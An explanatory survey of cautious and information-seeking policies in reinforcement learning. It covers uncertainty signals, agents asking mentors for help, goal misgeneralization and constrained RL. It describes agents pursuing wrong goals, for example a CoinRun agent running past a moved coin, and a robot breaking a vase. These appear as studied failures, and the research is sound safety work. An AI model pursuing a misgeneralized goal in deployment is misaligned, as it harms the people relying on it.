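# Cautious and information-seeking policies in reinforcement learning under uncertainty

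## What does it mean for a learning agent to be cautious?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. It suits tasks in which one decision affects the next, such as driving a car or running a power grid. These agents usually do well in situations that resemble their training. In unfamiliar situations, they tend to carry on as before, whereas a cautious agent would slow down, take a safer option, hand over control or seek more information. The position paper *AI Agent Safety is a Reinforcement Learning Problem* argues that today's AI agents face problems of the same form, with long-term objectives and delayed consequences.

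### A small driving task

*Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2025) includes a toy driving task that illustrates most of the basic concepts. The agent drives a car at a speed between 0 and 3 along a two-lane road with a shoulder on each side, while obstacles come towards it. The *state* consists of the car's position and speed and the positions of the obstacles. In each state the agent picks one of five *actions*: change lane to the left, change lane to the right, accelerate, brake or cruise. It receives a *reward* after each action: +1 for every space forward, −2 for every space off the road, and −2 times the car's speed for hitting an obstacle. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state.

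The agent aims for the largest *return*, which is the sum of the rewards from now on, with distant ones counting for less. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, writes it as

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the *discount factor* $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. With $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward matters. In the driving task with $\gamma = 0.9$, three steps at speed 3 on a clear road return 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 = 8.13. A collision in the second step lowers this by 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, to 2.73. At speed 1, the same collision lowers the return by only 1.8, but three steps on a clear road return only 2.71.

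A *Markov decision process* (MDP) consists of the states, actions, rewards and discount factor, along with the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. Since actions can have random results, the agent usually aims for the highest *expected* return, which is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An agent with this goal will accept a good deal of risk. If a collision is equally likely at speeds 1 and 3, speed 3 earns more on average as long as the chance of a collision in each step is below one half.

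An agent rarely knows its MDP beforehand. Many methods estimate each action's return from experience and then follow the *greedy* policy, which takes the action with the highest estimate.

### Why agents extrapolate

The estimates usually come from a neural network fitted to the states the agent visited in training. The network produces a number for any input, including a state unlike any it was trained on, and the greedy rule does not distinguish well-supported estimates from guesses. Taking the maximum makes this worse because, as Mohammedalamen and colleagues point out, the rule passes over a safe action with a small, reliable reward as soon as one alternative happens to look promising.

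Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a robot that learns to make coffee on a surface holding only mugs and ingredients. When deployed, it finds a vase there. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, and the robot's training data fit all three equally well. A reward function that punishes broken vases and one that ignores them give the same rewards in every training episode, so more practice on a surface without vases would not favour either. The driving task is ambiguous in the same way if obstacles stand only on the shoulders during training. The data then fit both a reward function that penalises every collision and one that penalises only collisions on the shoulder, and the two give different rewards only when the car hits an obstacle in the lane.

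*Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions of training and those of use, and a state unlike those in training is *out-of-distribution*. Plaut collects cases in which such shifts did harm or could have. Zech and colleagues found in 2018 that networks trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from one hospital did worse on X-rays from others. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that a self-driving car hit a pedestrian partly because it could not identify someone crossing outside a crosswalk.

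Broader training makes unfamiliar situations rarer but cannot eliminate them. Plaut grants that adding vases to the training data would solve the vase example, but no training set covers everything a general-purpose agent will meet, because new situations keep arising after training. Constant human supervision is also impractical, since there are too many systems to watch and people react too slowly to check every action in time. Developers therefore also need to design how the agent behaves in the situations that remain unfamiliar. Some failures don't come from unfamiliar situations at all. They already occur in training, and developers miss them or decide to accept them.

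### Deployment and learning on the job

How an agent can respond to an unfamiliar state depends partly on whether it is still learning. In the *train-and-deploy* setting, the agent receives rewards only during training, and its policy stays fixed afterwards. In *continual learning*, the agent keeps receiving rewards and updating its policy. Mohammedalamen and colleagues study train-and-deploy, which they describe as the more common arrangement. The agent's first reaction to something new is what counts in that setting, because its policy won't be corrected afterwards.

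A fixed policy can still use new information if it takes past observations into account. For example, it can ask a question and act on the reply. Murphy notes, however, that policies with this kind of memory typically do not plan to gather information, because they do not explicitly represent uncertainty. Information-gathering behaviour can arise through meta-learning, in which an agent trains on many related tasks and so learns how to learn a new one.

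An agent that learns while acting can correct its mistakes if it survives them. Liaw and Plaut (2026) observe in *Learning When Not to Learn* that nearly all the theory of sequential decisions assumes that errors are recoverable, but that in high-stakes uses a single action can do irreparable damage.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an influential early list of safety problems, covers both settings, using an office cleaning robot as its running example. Under safe exploration, the robot should experiment with ways of mopping but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Common exploration rules make no attempt to avoid such dangers, because they try actions at random or treat untried ones as promising. Under robustness to distributional change, a robot moved from a factory floor to an office might use harsh cleaning materials there or wash the office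 pets with soap. Amodei and colleagues wanted a system in changed conditions to perform well often, and to detect when it is performing badly so that it can act conservatively or ask a human. Cautious policies address the second requirement.

### Chance and ignorance

Someone about to roll a die may be unsure which number will come up, and also whether the die is fair. The first doubt is *aleatoric uncertainty*, which comes from chance in the environment and can't be removed by learning. The second is *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from lack of knowledge, and a few hundred rolls would remove most of it. The driving task can involve both. Obstacles may come into view at random, while the cost of a collision in the lane is fixed, but the agent has had no opportunity to learn it. The coffee robot's uncertainty is entirely epistemic, and the vase's owner could resolve it by answering a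 question.

Epistemic uncertainty is often defined as uncertainty that shrinks with more data. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that whether it shrinks depends on where the data come from. In Young's example, the world has two regions and one hidden bit. All the training data come from the first region, where each label is a fair coin flip, independent of the bit. In the second region, the label equals the bit. A learner that must predict a label in the second region starts with one bit of uncertainty. A billion more samples from the first region would not reduce that uncertainty, but a single observation from the second would remove it.

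The clear kitchen surface is the first region and the surface with a vase is the second. Young also analyzes the case where a small share of the training data comes from the informative region, with some noise in its labels. The number of samples needed is then inversely proportional to that share. If one kitchen in ten thousand has a vase, a robot that trains in a few hundred kitchens is hardly better off than one that never sees a vase. An agent that acts can also get the missing observation itself, by looking closely, running a test or asking.

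The boundary of aleatoric uncertainty can also move. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty in classifiers, notes that measuring additional features can reduce the supposedly irreducible part. In the driving task, the car sees two spaces ahead but moves three per step at top speed, so some of what looks like chance comes from its limited view. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) rejects the two-way split as too coarse for researchers' needs and proposes starting from the decision at hand and the losses attached to it. That is sound advice for building a measure of uncertainty, but the old distinction is still useful for choosing an action because it separates the doubts that an inspection or a question could settle from those it could not.

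### Four ways to respond

An agent that has some sign it is uncertain can proceed anyway, avoid whatever it is uncertain about, switch to a *fallback policy* (a behaviour trusted to be safe, though often low in reward), or seek information. To compare these options, suppose the coffee robot receives a reward of 10 for fetching coffee by reaching straight across, which knocks the vase over and breaks it, and 8 for taking the slower way round. Breaking the vase adds 6 if the owner wanted to be rid of it, 0 if the owner does not care, and −6 if the owner was fond of it. Asking subtracts 1, and stopping work gives a reward of 0.

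| Response | Breaking is good | Breaking is neutral | Breaking is bad | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed: reach across | 16 | 10 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Avoid: go round | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Fall back: stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Seek information: ask, then do what is best | 15 | 9 | 7 | 10.3 | 7 |

A robot whose single reward estimate ignores vases reaches across. If the robot instead treats the three possibilities as equally likely and maximises the average reward, it asks, and would do so as long as asking lowers its reward by less than about 1.3. A robot that guards against the worst case goes round without asking, because the worst answer would send it round anyway, with 1 less reward for having asked. So an agent can be averse to risk or seek information without doing the other.

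The value of stopping depends less on the robot's understanding of the kitchen than the other values in the table do, even though stopping looks pointless there. But stopping is not always safe. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot that stops acting while carrying a heavy box. Engineers who know the dangers in advance can write a better fallback, such as making a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works as long as the dangers are few and familiar.

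An agent that asks for help needs something safe to do while it waits, because people answer slowly. In Plaut's proposal, the agent requests help and does nothing, or follows a fallback policy, until help comes. A supervisor can't predict a random outcome such as a coin flip, but Plaut argues that the agent should still pass risky decisions of that sort to the supervisor, who may well choose to take the risk.

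### A definition of caution

Mohammedalamen and colleagues define caution as "risk aversion in the face of epistemic uncertainty", meaning the uncertainty that remains after the agent has interacted with its environment many times. They want the definition to capture three habits people show in unfamiliar settings: people seek additional oversight when they can get it, they prefer the more certain outcome when options look about equally good, and they prefer situations in which a mistake does less harm. A driver does the last of these by slowing down on the first snow-covered road of the year. In the toy task, braking from speed 3 to speed 1 cuts the penalty for a collision from 6 to 2.

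The definition does not cover aversion to risk itself. A gambler who turns down a fair bet on a die known to be fair is risk-averse but not cautious in this sense. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya et al., 2022) similarly distinguishes risk-sensitive agents from ambiguity-sensitive ones, which act differently when they recognise that they lack knowledge. An agent that maximises its average return over all the possibilities is neutral to both risk and ambiguity. The averaging robot in the table is such an agent, and it knocks the vase over when it cannot ask.

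Seeking oversight fits the definition less easily than the other two habits do, since the worst-case robot never asked for help. Risk aversion leads an agent to seek oversight when asking for help is itself the safe option. In the experiments of Mohammedalamen and colleagues, asking for help is an action with a small, dependable reward, and the agent learns nothing from any reply. They also warned, in the 2021 preprint of their paper, that a policy built to withstand epistemic uncertainty behaves cautiously only if the agent has a suitable *belief*, which is its probability distribution over the possible reward functions. For example, aversion to uncertainty will not make a robot careful around vases if it is wrongly certain that they do not matter.

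Much of the literature uses the word "conservative" for related but different things. Amodei and colleagues apply it to a reliable baseline policy that an agent might depart from only slightly. In *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization*, Choi and colleagues (2024) study classifiers that should be less confident about unfamiliar inputs, a problem that doesn't involve a sequence of actions. In conservative Q-learning, a method for learning from a fixed dataset, the word refers to deliberately low estimates of return.

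### Three questions for every method

Constraints, risk-sensitive objectives, penalties for uncertainty and requests for help can all make an agent behave more safely. We can distinguish them by asking three questions.

Methods for making an agent cautious differ in what someone must specify in advance. A rule against breaking vases protects only vases, and someone has to anticipate that problem to write the rule. Other methods need something less specific, such as a trusted fallback policy, a person to consult, or a number that sets how averse to risk the agent should be.

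Cautious methods differ in which kind of uncertainty they respond to. A method that guards against random bad outcomes has no effect in the robot's kitchen, because nothing there is random.

Cautious agents differ in whether they seek information or only avoid what they don't know. If the vase turns out not to matter, an agent that keeps going around it loses 2 units of reward on every cup of coffee for as long as the vase stands there, while an agent that asks whether it matters loses 1 unit once.

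## How does an agent know that it is uncertain, and how good is the signal?

To slow down, stop or ask at the right moment, an agent needs an *uncertainty signal*, a number meant to show how uncertain its predictions are. In most designs, the agent acts cautiously when this number is above a threshold and otherwise follows its usual policy. How well this works depends on what the number measures.

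### How agents compute the signal

An *ensemble* is a set of models trained on the same data from different starting points, often with a different random resample of the data for each. Plentiful data push the models towards similar predictions. Where data are scarce the models are free to differ, so the spread of their predictions can serve as a signal. For $M$ models that predict the next state, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, write the score as

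$$z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left\lVert \hat{s}^{(m)}_{t+1} - \bar{s}_{t+1}\right\rVert^2$$

where $\hat{s}^{(m)}_{t+1}$ is the prediction of model $m$ and $\bar{s}_{t+1}$ is the average prediction. They warn that disagreement is not a probability. A score of 0.3 may be alarming in one task and ordinary in another.

*Monte Carlo dropout* gets a similar spread of answers from one network, without the compute needed to train several. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units on each pass during training. If the agent leaves it on after training and runs the same input through the network many times, the answers vary, and the agent can use this variation in place of an ensemble's disagreement. *When to ASK* (Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 passes and switches off each unit with probability 0.2.

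Both methods are substitutes for Bayesian inference that take less computation. Bayesian inference starts with a probability distribution over possible models and updates it with data. A *Gaussian process* does this exactly for one family of models. It starts from a kernel, an assumption about how strongly the values at any two inputs are correlated. Suppose the value at one input has a variance of 1, and the agent exactly observes the value at another input, which has correlation $\rho$ with the first. The variance at the first input falls to $1-\rho^2$, which is 0.19 for $\rho = 0.9$ and 0.99 for $\rho = 0.1$. With a fixed kernel, the variance depends on where the data lie and not on the observed values, so it is only as good as the kernel's measure of similarity.

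Other methods measure distance to the training data directly. The *Mahalanobis distance* is the distance from the average training state, scaled by how much the states usually vary in each direction. If a car's speed usually varies by 1 and its position by 10, a difference of 5 from the average is extreme for speed but normal for position. *Deep SVDD*, a learned novelty detector, trains a network to map familiar states into a small sphere and scores a new state by its distance from the centre. These methods measure unfamiliarity, which is not quite the same as uncertainty, since the coffee robot can know what to do in a kitchen even when new wallpaper makes it unfamiliar.

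The cheapest signal is the highest probability in the agent's own output. Many policy networks compute a score $L(a)$, called a logit, for each action $a$, and convert the scores to probabilities with the softmax function:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{L(a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{L(b)}}$$

A low maximum probability suggests that the agent is unsure. Common variants use the gap between the top two probabilities, or the *entropy*, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the probabilities show only how the options compare. A driving policy that gives two lanes a probability of 0.5 each may have found two equally good lanes, or it may have no basis for choosing.

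### Separating ignorance from chance

Suppose two models predict the probability that an obstacle will swerve. If both predict 0.5, they agree that the obstacle is equally likely to swerve or not. If one predicts 0 and the other 1, each prediction is certain and at least one is wrong. The average is 0.5 in both cases, but the agent would expect to learn something by investigating only in the second, where the models disagree.

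Entropy makes the split exact. For a probability distribution $p$ it is $H(p) = -\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)$, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. With $N$ models and an average prediction $\bar{p}$,

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H(p_i) \;+\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_a p_i(a)\log\frac{p_i(a)}{\bar p(a)}$$

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual models, which estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The second is their disagreement, which estimates epistemic uncertainty. Both pairs of models have a total of 1 bit, which is all in the first term for the pair at 0.5 and 0.5 and all in the second for the pair at 0 and 1. Models that predict 0.25 and 0.75 have 0.81 bits in the first term and 0.19 in the second.

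Either term can be misleading. A poorly trained model may predict a probability of 0.5 because it hasn't learned the right one, and the formula will attribute that uncertainty to chance. Models that share a mistaken assumption won't disagree about it, so the disagreement term will miss the error.

### Calibration and ranking

A signal is *calibrated* if its values work as probabilities, so that 80% of the answers a model gives a probability of 80% are right. Ranking right answers above wrong ones is a separate ability. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, give the example of a model whose top probability is 0.9 whenever it is right and 0.8 whenever it is wrong. This model is badly calibrated, but a threshold of 0.85 would catch every error. A model that reports 0.7 for every answer and is right 70% of the time is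 perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't be used to pick out errors. The usual measure of ranking is the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one.

Calibration matters when the agent has to weigh the reward for a right answer against the penalty for a wrong one. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $c$ points and declining to answer earns nothing. An agent with probability $p$ of being right should answer if $p - c(1-p) > 0$, which means $p > c/(1+c)$. The threshold is 1/2 for $c = 1$ and 2/3 for $c = 2$. An overconfident model that follows this rule answers too often. A signal that only ranks answers well by how likely they are to be right can still be useful, but someone has to supply examples with known answers to find the right threshold.

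Language models are a convenient test because they produce a probability for every word or letter they write. Plaut and colleagues used the probability of the chosen letter as the signal on multiple-choice questions, and the 2025 revision of their study covered 15 chat models and five question sets. The models were consistently overconfident. Across the 14 models in the October 2024 version, there was no statistically clear correlation between accuracy and calibration error (−0.21).

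The ranking did improve with accuracy (correlation of 0.83). Falcon 7B answered 29% of the questions correctly and had an AUROC of 0.52, while GPT-4 Turbo answered 87% correctly and had an AUROC of 0.86. The relationship was loose in the middle of the range, where SOLAR 10.7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo both answered about 67% correctly but had AUROCs of 0.60 and 0.76.

Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that language models are well calibrated before developers train them for chat. Plaut concludes that chat training distorts the information about uncertainty without erasing it.

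Plaut and colleagues tested whether the ranking was good enough to act on by letting the models decline to answer. They used 20 questions with known answers to set each model's threshold, and scored the models on a scale where 100 means every answer is right. With $c = 2$, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 1.7 to 27.0 and GPT-4 Turbo's from 60.0 to 65.2. Falcon 7B made the largest gain, from −112.9 to −2.7, but it would have scored 0 by declining every question. With $c = 1$, GPT-4 Turbo gained only 0.3, since an accurate model has few errors to avoid and many right answers to lose.

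These models were from 2023 and 2024, and each answer was a single letter. The probability of a longer text is harder to interpret. *When are likely answers right?* studied the probabilities of whole answers and found that searching for the most probable text often produces answers that are more probable but less correct.

### Detecting faults

Agents also have to notice when a sensor or a motor fails. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared 15 detectors in six simulated environments, including a lunar lander, several walking robots and a video game. The four kinds of fault tested were noisy sensors, sensors that drop to zero, a sudden shift in all the readings and a stuck actuator. Ensemble disagreement had an average AUROC of 0.864 and Mahalanobis distance 0.827, so both carry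 information about faults.

Detectors that compare a prediction with what happened did better. The prediction error of a single model scored 0.911. The best detector scored 0.958, partly because it averaged over 20 steps and corrected for how the score normally changes during an episode. But the agent can compute a prediction error only after it has acted. Disagreement, though a weaker signal, is available beforehand, which matters when the agent cannot undo its first mistake.

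Careless testing can make a detector look much better than it is. For eight of the 15 detectors, scores drifted so much during an episode that the detectors appeared to find a fault a third of the way through runs that had none. In the earlier lunar lander tests, one detector's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.54 when Mittag and colleagues compared faulty and clean runs at the same time step.

Some faults remained hard to detect even with a fair comparison. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, the best of eight detectors scored only 0.70 on sensor readings that arrived late, because a late reading looks normal by itself. The best score was 0.64 when the lander's motion changed only on steps that used the main engine.

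### The moved coin

Unlike an agent with a fault that disturbs its readings or movements, the coffee robot in its kitchen works properly but may have learned the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as a failure in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. One of their tests uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over gaps and enemies to reach a coin. During training, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learns to collect it about 95% of the time. When the coin is somewhere else, the agent runs past it to the right-hand wall.

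Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let this agent ask for help. On each step, the agent could take its own action or one chosen by an expert, a second agent trained on levels where the coin had been moved. Trinh and colleagues plotted the average return against the share of steps on which the agent asked for help. This lets readers compare signals at the same rate of asking. Otherwise, any signal would look good if it triggered help all the time.

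Five signals based on the agent's action probabilities all did better than never asking for help. But with these signals, the agent asked mostly after it had made its mistake and reached the far wall, and rarely near the misplaced coin. Deep SVDD did better, especially when it used the agent's internal features instead of the raw image. Yet an agent that asked at random, with the same probability on every step, clearly beat the five signals and roughly matched Deep SVDD.

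To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two asking rules directly on levels with moved coins, which would rarely be possible in practice. With the rule that used the game image, the agent asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. With the rule that used the agent's internal features, it asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without. The agent had never needed to tell the coin from the wall, and its features apparently did not represent the coin, so a detector that relied on them was unlikely to register that the coin had moved.

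Czempin and colleagues (2026), whose results Plaut summarises, had the mentor play the rest of the level once the agent asked for help. Their baseline handed over randomly chosen levels from the start, and neither ensemble disagreement nor Deep SVDD beat it. The two best methods were simple. One asks when the highest action probability falls below a threshold, and the other asks with a fixed probability $q$ on every step, whatever the state.

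Plaut suspects that standard detectors are better suited to larger changes than a small yellow coin in a new place. An ensemble trained on the original levels has another problem. "Get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward there, so every member can learn to go right, in which case they all agree. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove that if levels that separate two such goals are rare enough in training, a policy can pursue the wrong one and still be close to optimal. They propose training on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return, which helps if the training environment can produce levels that separate the goals.

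The fixed-probability rule works because the longer a level lasts, the more likely the agent is to have asked for help. The chance that it has asked by step $t$ is $1-(1-q)^t$. With $q = 0.01$, this is about 40% after 50 steps and 87% after 200. If the coin lies in the agent's path, the level ends early, usually without a request. If the agent misses the coin, it waits at the wall until it asks. Waiting there does no harm, so the agent can still finish the level if help comes late.

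The rule would fail if touching the wall killed the character. If the agent took 50 steps to reach the wall, then with $q = 0.01$ it would die before asking in about 60% of the levels in which it missed the coin. Raising $q$ to 0.06 would cut that to about 5%, but the agent would then hand over nearly every level that lasts 50 steps, including those it could have finished alone.

The probability threshold may depend on the same harmless wall. In 2024, the agent's confidence dropped mainly at that wall, where taking one action from the mentor did little good. If the mentor takes over permanently, it can go back for the coin.

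Random asking also does well outside CoinRun. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and a simulated robot arm. No method came first in more than three environments, and random asking beat more sophisticated methods in several. Signals based on the agent's output probabilities did better than Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19.

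An agent in that study had to choose its threshold for asking before it had encountered either the expert or the new tasks. Danesh and colleagues therefore simulated the test by training a deliberately weak agent on a few tasks and having the original agent act as the expert. Choosing thresholds under the true test conditions instead made little difference in most environments, but replacing the whole asking rule with one trained under those conditions brought large gains in 10 of the 19. The main weakness was therefore the original rule, which reduces everything the agent observes to one number.

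### Calling a language model when unsure

Monteiro and colleagues used a language model as the mentor in a method called ASK. Their agent crosses FrozenLake, a grid with holes in the ice, and receives a reward of 1 if it reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. At each step, it computes the two entropy terms using Monte Carlo dropout and adds them. If the sum exceeds a threshold, a Qwen language model receives the agent's intended move and a description of the nearby squares, then chooses the move for the agent.

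Adding the two terms loses the distinction between them. The sum is the entropy of the average prediction, which is the same whether two passes both give 0.5 or one gives 0 and the other gives 1. Moves in this version of the grid had no random effects, so the "aleatoric" term could not measure chance in the environment. It could be high simply because two routes were equally short.

Monteiro and colleagues trained the agent on 8×8 maps, then tested it on 8×8 maps with holes in new places and on smaller maps. The table shows the average reward by language model size, in billions of parameters (B).

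| Mentor | 8×8 | 7×7 | 6×6 | 5×5 | 4×4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 0.5B | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.5B | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| 3B | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 7B | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 14B | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 32B | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 72B | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

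On the 8×8 maps, no language model improved on the agent alone. The two largest models were called on 43% and 29% of steps but almost never changed the move. On the smaller maps, the agent failed alone but succeeded with help from the two largest models. Performance did not rise steadily with model size, since the 1.5B model did better than the next three larger ones.

The rescue is little evidence of how good the uncertainty signal is, because on the smaller maps the signal exceeded the threshold on every step and the language model chose every move. A rule that called the model on every map of a new size would have had the same effect. It is also unclear how much the agent's suggestions contributed, because language models that played alone scored near zero on one set of maps and far better on another.

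### Policies built on a weak signal

Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms when danger is rare. When set to catch 95% of faulty steps, Mittag and colleagues' best detector also flagged 12.8% of clean ones. Suppose an agent with such a detector takes 10,000 steps, of which 100 are dangerous. The detector catches 95 of them but also raises about 1,267 false alarms on the other 9,900 steps. An agent that avoids whatever it is unsure about would take a needless detour at each false alarm. If it asks for help instead, its supervisor gets about 13 unnecessary questions for every useful one and may stop reading them carefully.

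On the five steps that its detector misses, the agent behaves as if it had no detector. More risk aversion would not help on those steps, just as it would not help a robot that is wrongly certain that vases do not matter. If the agent subtracts $k$ times an ensemble's disagreement from the estimated return of each action, the penalty is zero wherever the models agree, however large $k$ is. Theorems about agents that ask for help assume that the agent can measure exactly how unfamiliar a state is, so this problem does not arise in them.

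A lower threshold catches more of the errors the agent has some doubt about. But the agent would have to ask about nearly everything else before reaching the errors it makes with full confidence. Random requests are as likely to catch a confident error as any other, which may be part of why they were so hard to beat.

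## What does constrained reinforcement learning do about danger?

A designer who knows the dangers in advance can tell the agent about them without relying on an uncertainty signal. Constrained reinforcement learning does this with a second signal, the *cost*, which counts harm separately from reward. In the driving task, the cost might be 1 for each collision and 0 otherwise. The designer also sets a limit on the cost.

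A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) is an MDP with such a cost and a limit $d$. The agent looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected return and $J_c(\pi)$ is the expected total cost, usually discounted in the same way. A CMDP can also have several costs, each with its own limit.

### A price on danger

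Suppose a car can take a fast route, with a reward of 10 and an expected cost of 0.3, or a slow route, with a reward of 6 and an expected cost of 0.05. Its expected cost may not exceed 0.1. Always taking the fast route breaks this limit, and always taking the slow one leaves half of it unused. If the car takes the fast route with probability $p$, its expected cost is $0.05 + 0.25p$, which reaches 0.1 at $p = 0.2$. The best policy therefore takes the fast route 20% of the time, for an expected reward of $6 + 4 \times 0.2 = 6.8$.

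The *Lagrangian method* finds this balance by putting a price $\lambda$, called the multiplier, on each unit of cost:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d)$$

The agent first improves its policy for the current price, as if the reward were the original reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost. It then measures the policy's average cost and updates the price:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_c(\pi_k) - d)\bigr)$$

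The multiplier rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls while the policy is below it. The step size $\eta$ sets how fast.

With $\eta = 10$ and a starting multiplier of 0, the car first takes the fast route. Its cost exceeds the limit by 0.2, so the multiplier rises by 2 per update and reaches 16 after eight updates. The routes are then equally good, since $10 - 16 \times 0.3$ and $6 - 16 \times 0.05$ are both 5.2. One more round on the fast route raises the multiplier to 18. The car then switches to the slow route, which lowers the multiplier by 0.5 per update, returning it to 16 after four rounds. Over these five rounds, the car has taken the fast route once, which is the right proportion. With smaller steps, the multiplier settles at 16. It also measures how much expected reward would increase per unit of relaxation in the limit, so relaxing the limit from 0.10 to 0.11 would raise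 the expected reward by 0.16.

The car broke the limit in each of the first eight rounds because the multiplier had not yet risen enough. Multipliers in real experiments can also move quickly at first. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the average multiplier peaked within the first three episodes on most tasks, then slowly declined.

### The limit holds on average

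If each unit of cost is a collision, 100 trips under the best policy include about 20 on the fast route, with 6 collisions, and 80 on the slow route, with 4. The total of 10 meets the limit exactly, but a passenger on a fast trip faces a 30% chance of a collision, three times the limit. Expected cost can also be the same for rare disasters and small, regular costs. A cost of 10 on 1 run in 100, with no cost on the others, has the same average as a cost of 0.1 on every run.

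Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, instead limit the probability that a single run's total cost $C$ exceeds a threshold $\ell$. This probability is hard to estimate directly when it is small, since at 2% only one run in 50 counts as a violation. Their method, Canary, relies on Cantelli's inequality, which needs only the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of the cost. For $\mu < \ell$,

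$$P(C > \ell) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (\ell-\mu)^2}$$

With a threshold of 25, a mean of 11 and a standard deviation of 2, the bound is 4/200, or 2%. In three simulated tasks with a 2% target, Canary's policies exceeded the threshold on 0.2%, 1.1% and 1.6% of runs. A method that directly estimated the probability of exceeding the threshold did so on 3.0%, 6.0% and 4.1% of runs. The extra safety reduced the reward. On the first task, Canary earned 81 and the direct method earned 203.

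Both kinds of limit concern chance in the environment. Neither makes the agent more careful because it lacks knowledge.

### Constrained policy optimisation

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced CPO, an algorithm designed to keep every policy within the limit during training, not just the last one. CPO uses data from the current policy to predict the reward and cost of similar policies, then moves to the one with the highest predicted reward among those within the limit. Because the predictions are reliable only for small changes, CPO searches a *trust region*, the set of policies whose action probabilities differ from the current ones by at most $\delta$ on a standard measure. It also recomputes the multiplier at each update, which removes the lag. If no policy in the region meets the limit, CPO takes a step chosen only to reduce cost.

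Achiam and colleagues proved that the new policy's cost satisfies

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest change in expected cost, in any state, from choosing one action with the new policy instead of the old. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the last term is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon$, so the guarantee allows large violations. The proof also leaves out errors in the estimates. In practice, CPO did much better than the bound. It kept simulated robots close to the limit as they ran in circles inside a safe zone or collected apples among bombs.

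An ordinary Lagrangian method with equivalent policy updates often overshot or undershot the cost limit. On a four-legged robot, it looked safe until about iteration 350, when the robot learned to run and its cost spiked before the multiplier could adjust. Fixed penalties did worse. With a penalty of 1 per unit of cost, the same robot exceeded the limit, and with a penalty of 5 it never learned to earn any reward. A fixed penalty is hard to choose because a small change can completely switch the behavior. In the two-route example, the car always takes the fast route when the penalty is below 16 and the slow route when it is above 16.

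### Current methods and benchmarks

Recent work mostly tries to make the multiplier respond faster without overshooting. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) adds a penalty as soon as the policy breaks the limit and removes it once the policy is back within it. The penalty grows with the size of the violation, but is smaller where a slight change in the policy has a large effect on cost, since a strong correction there would overshoot. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats the multiplier as a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them.

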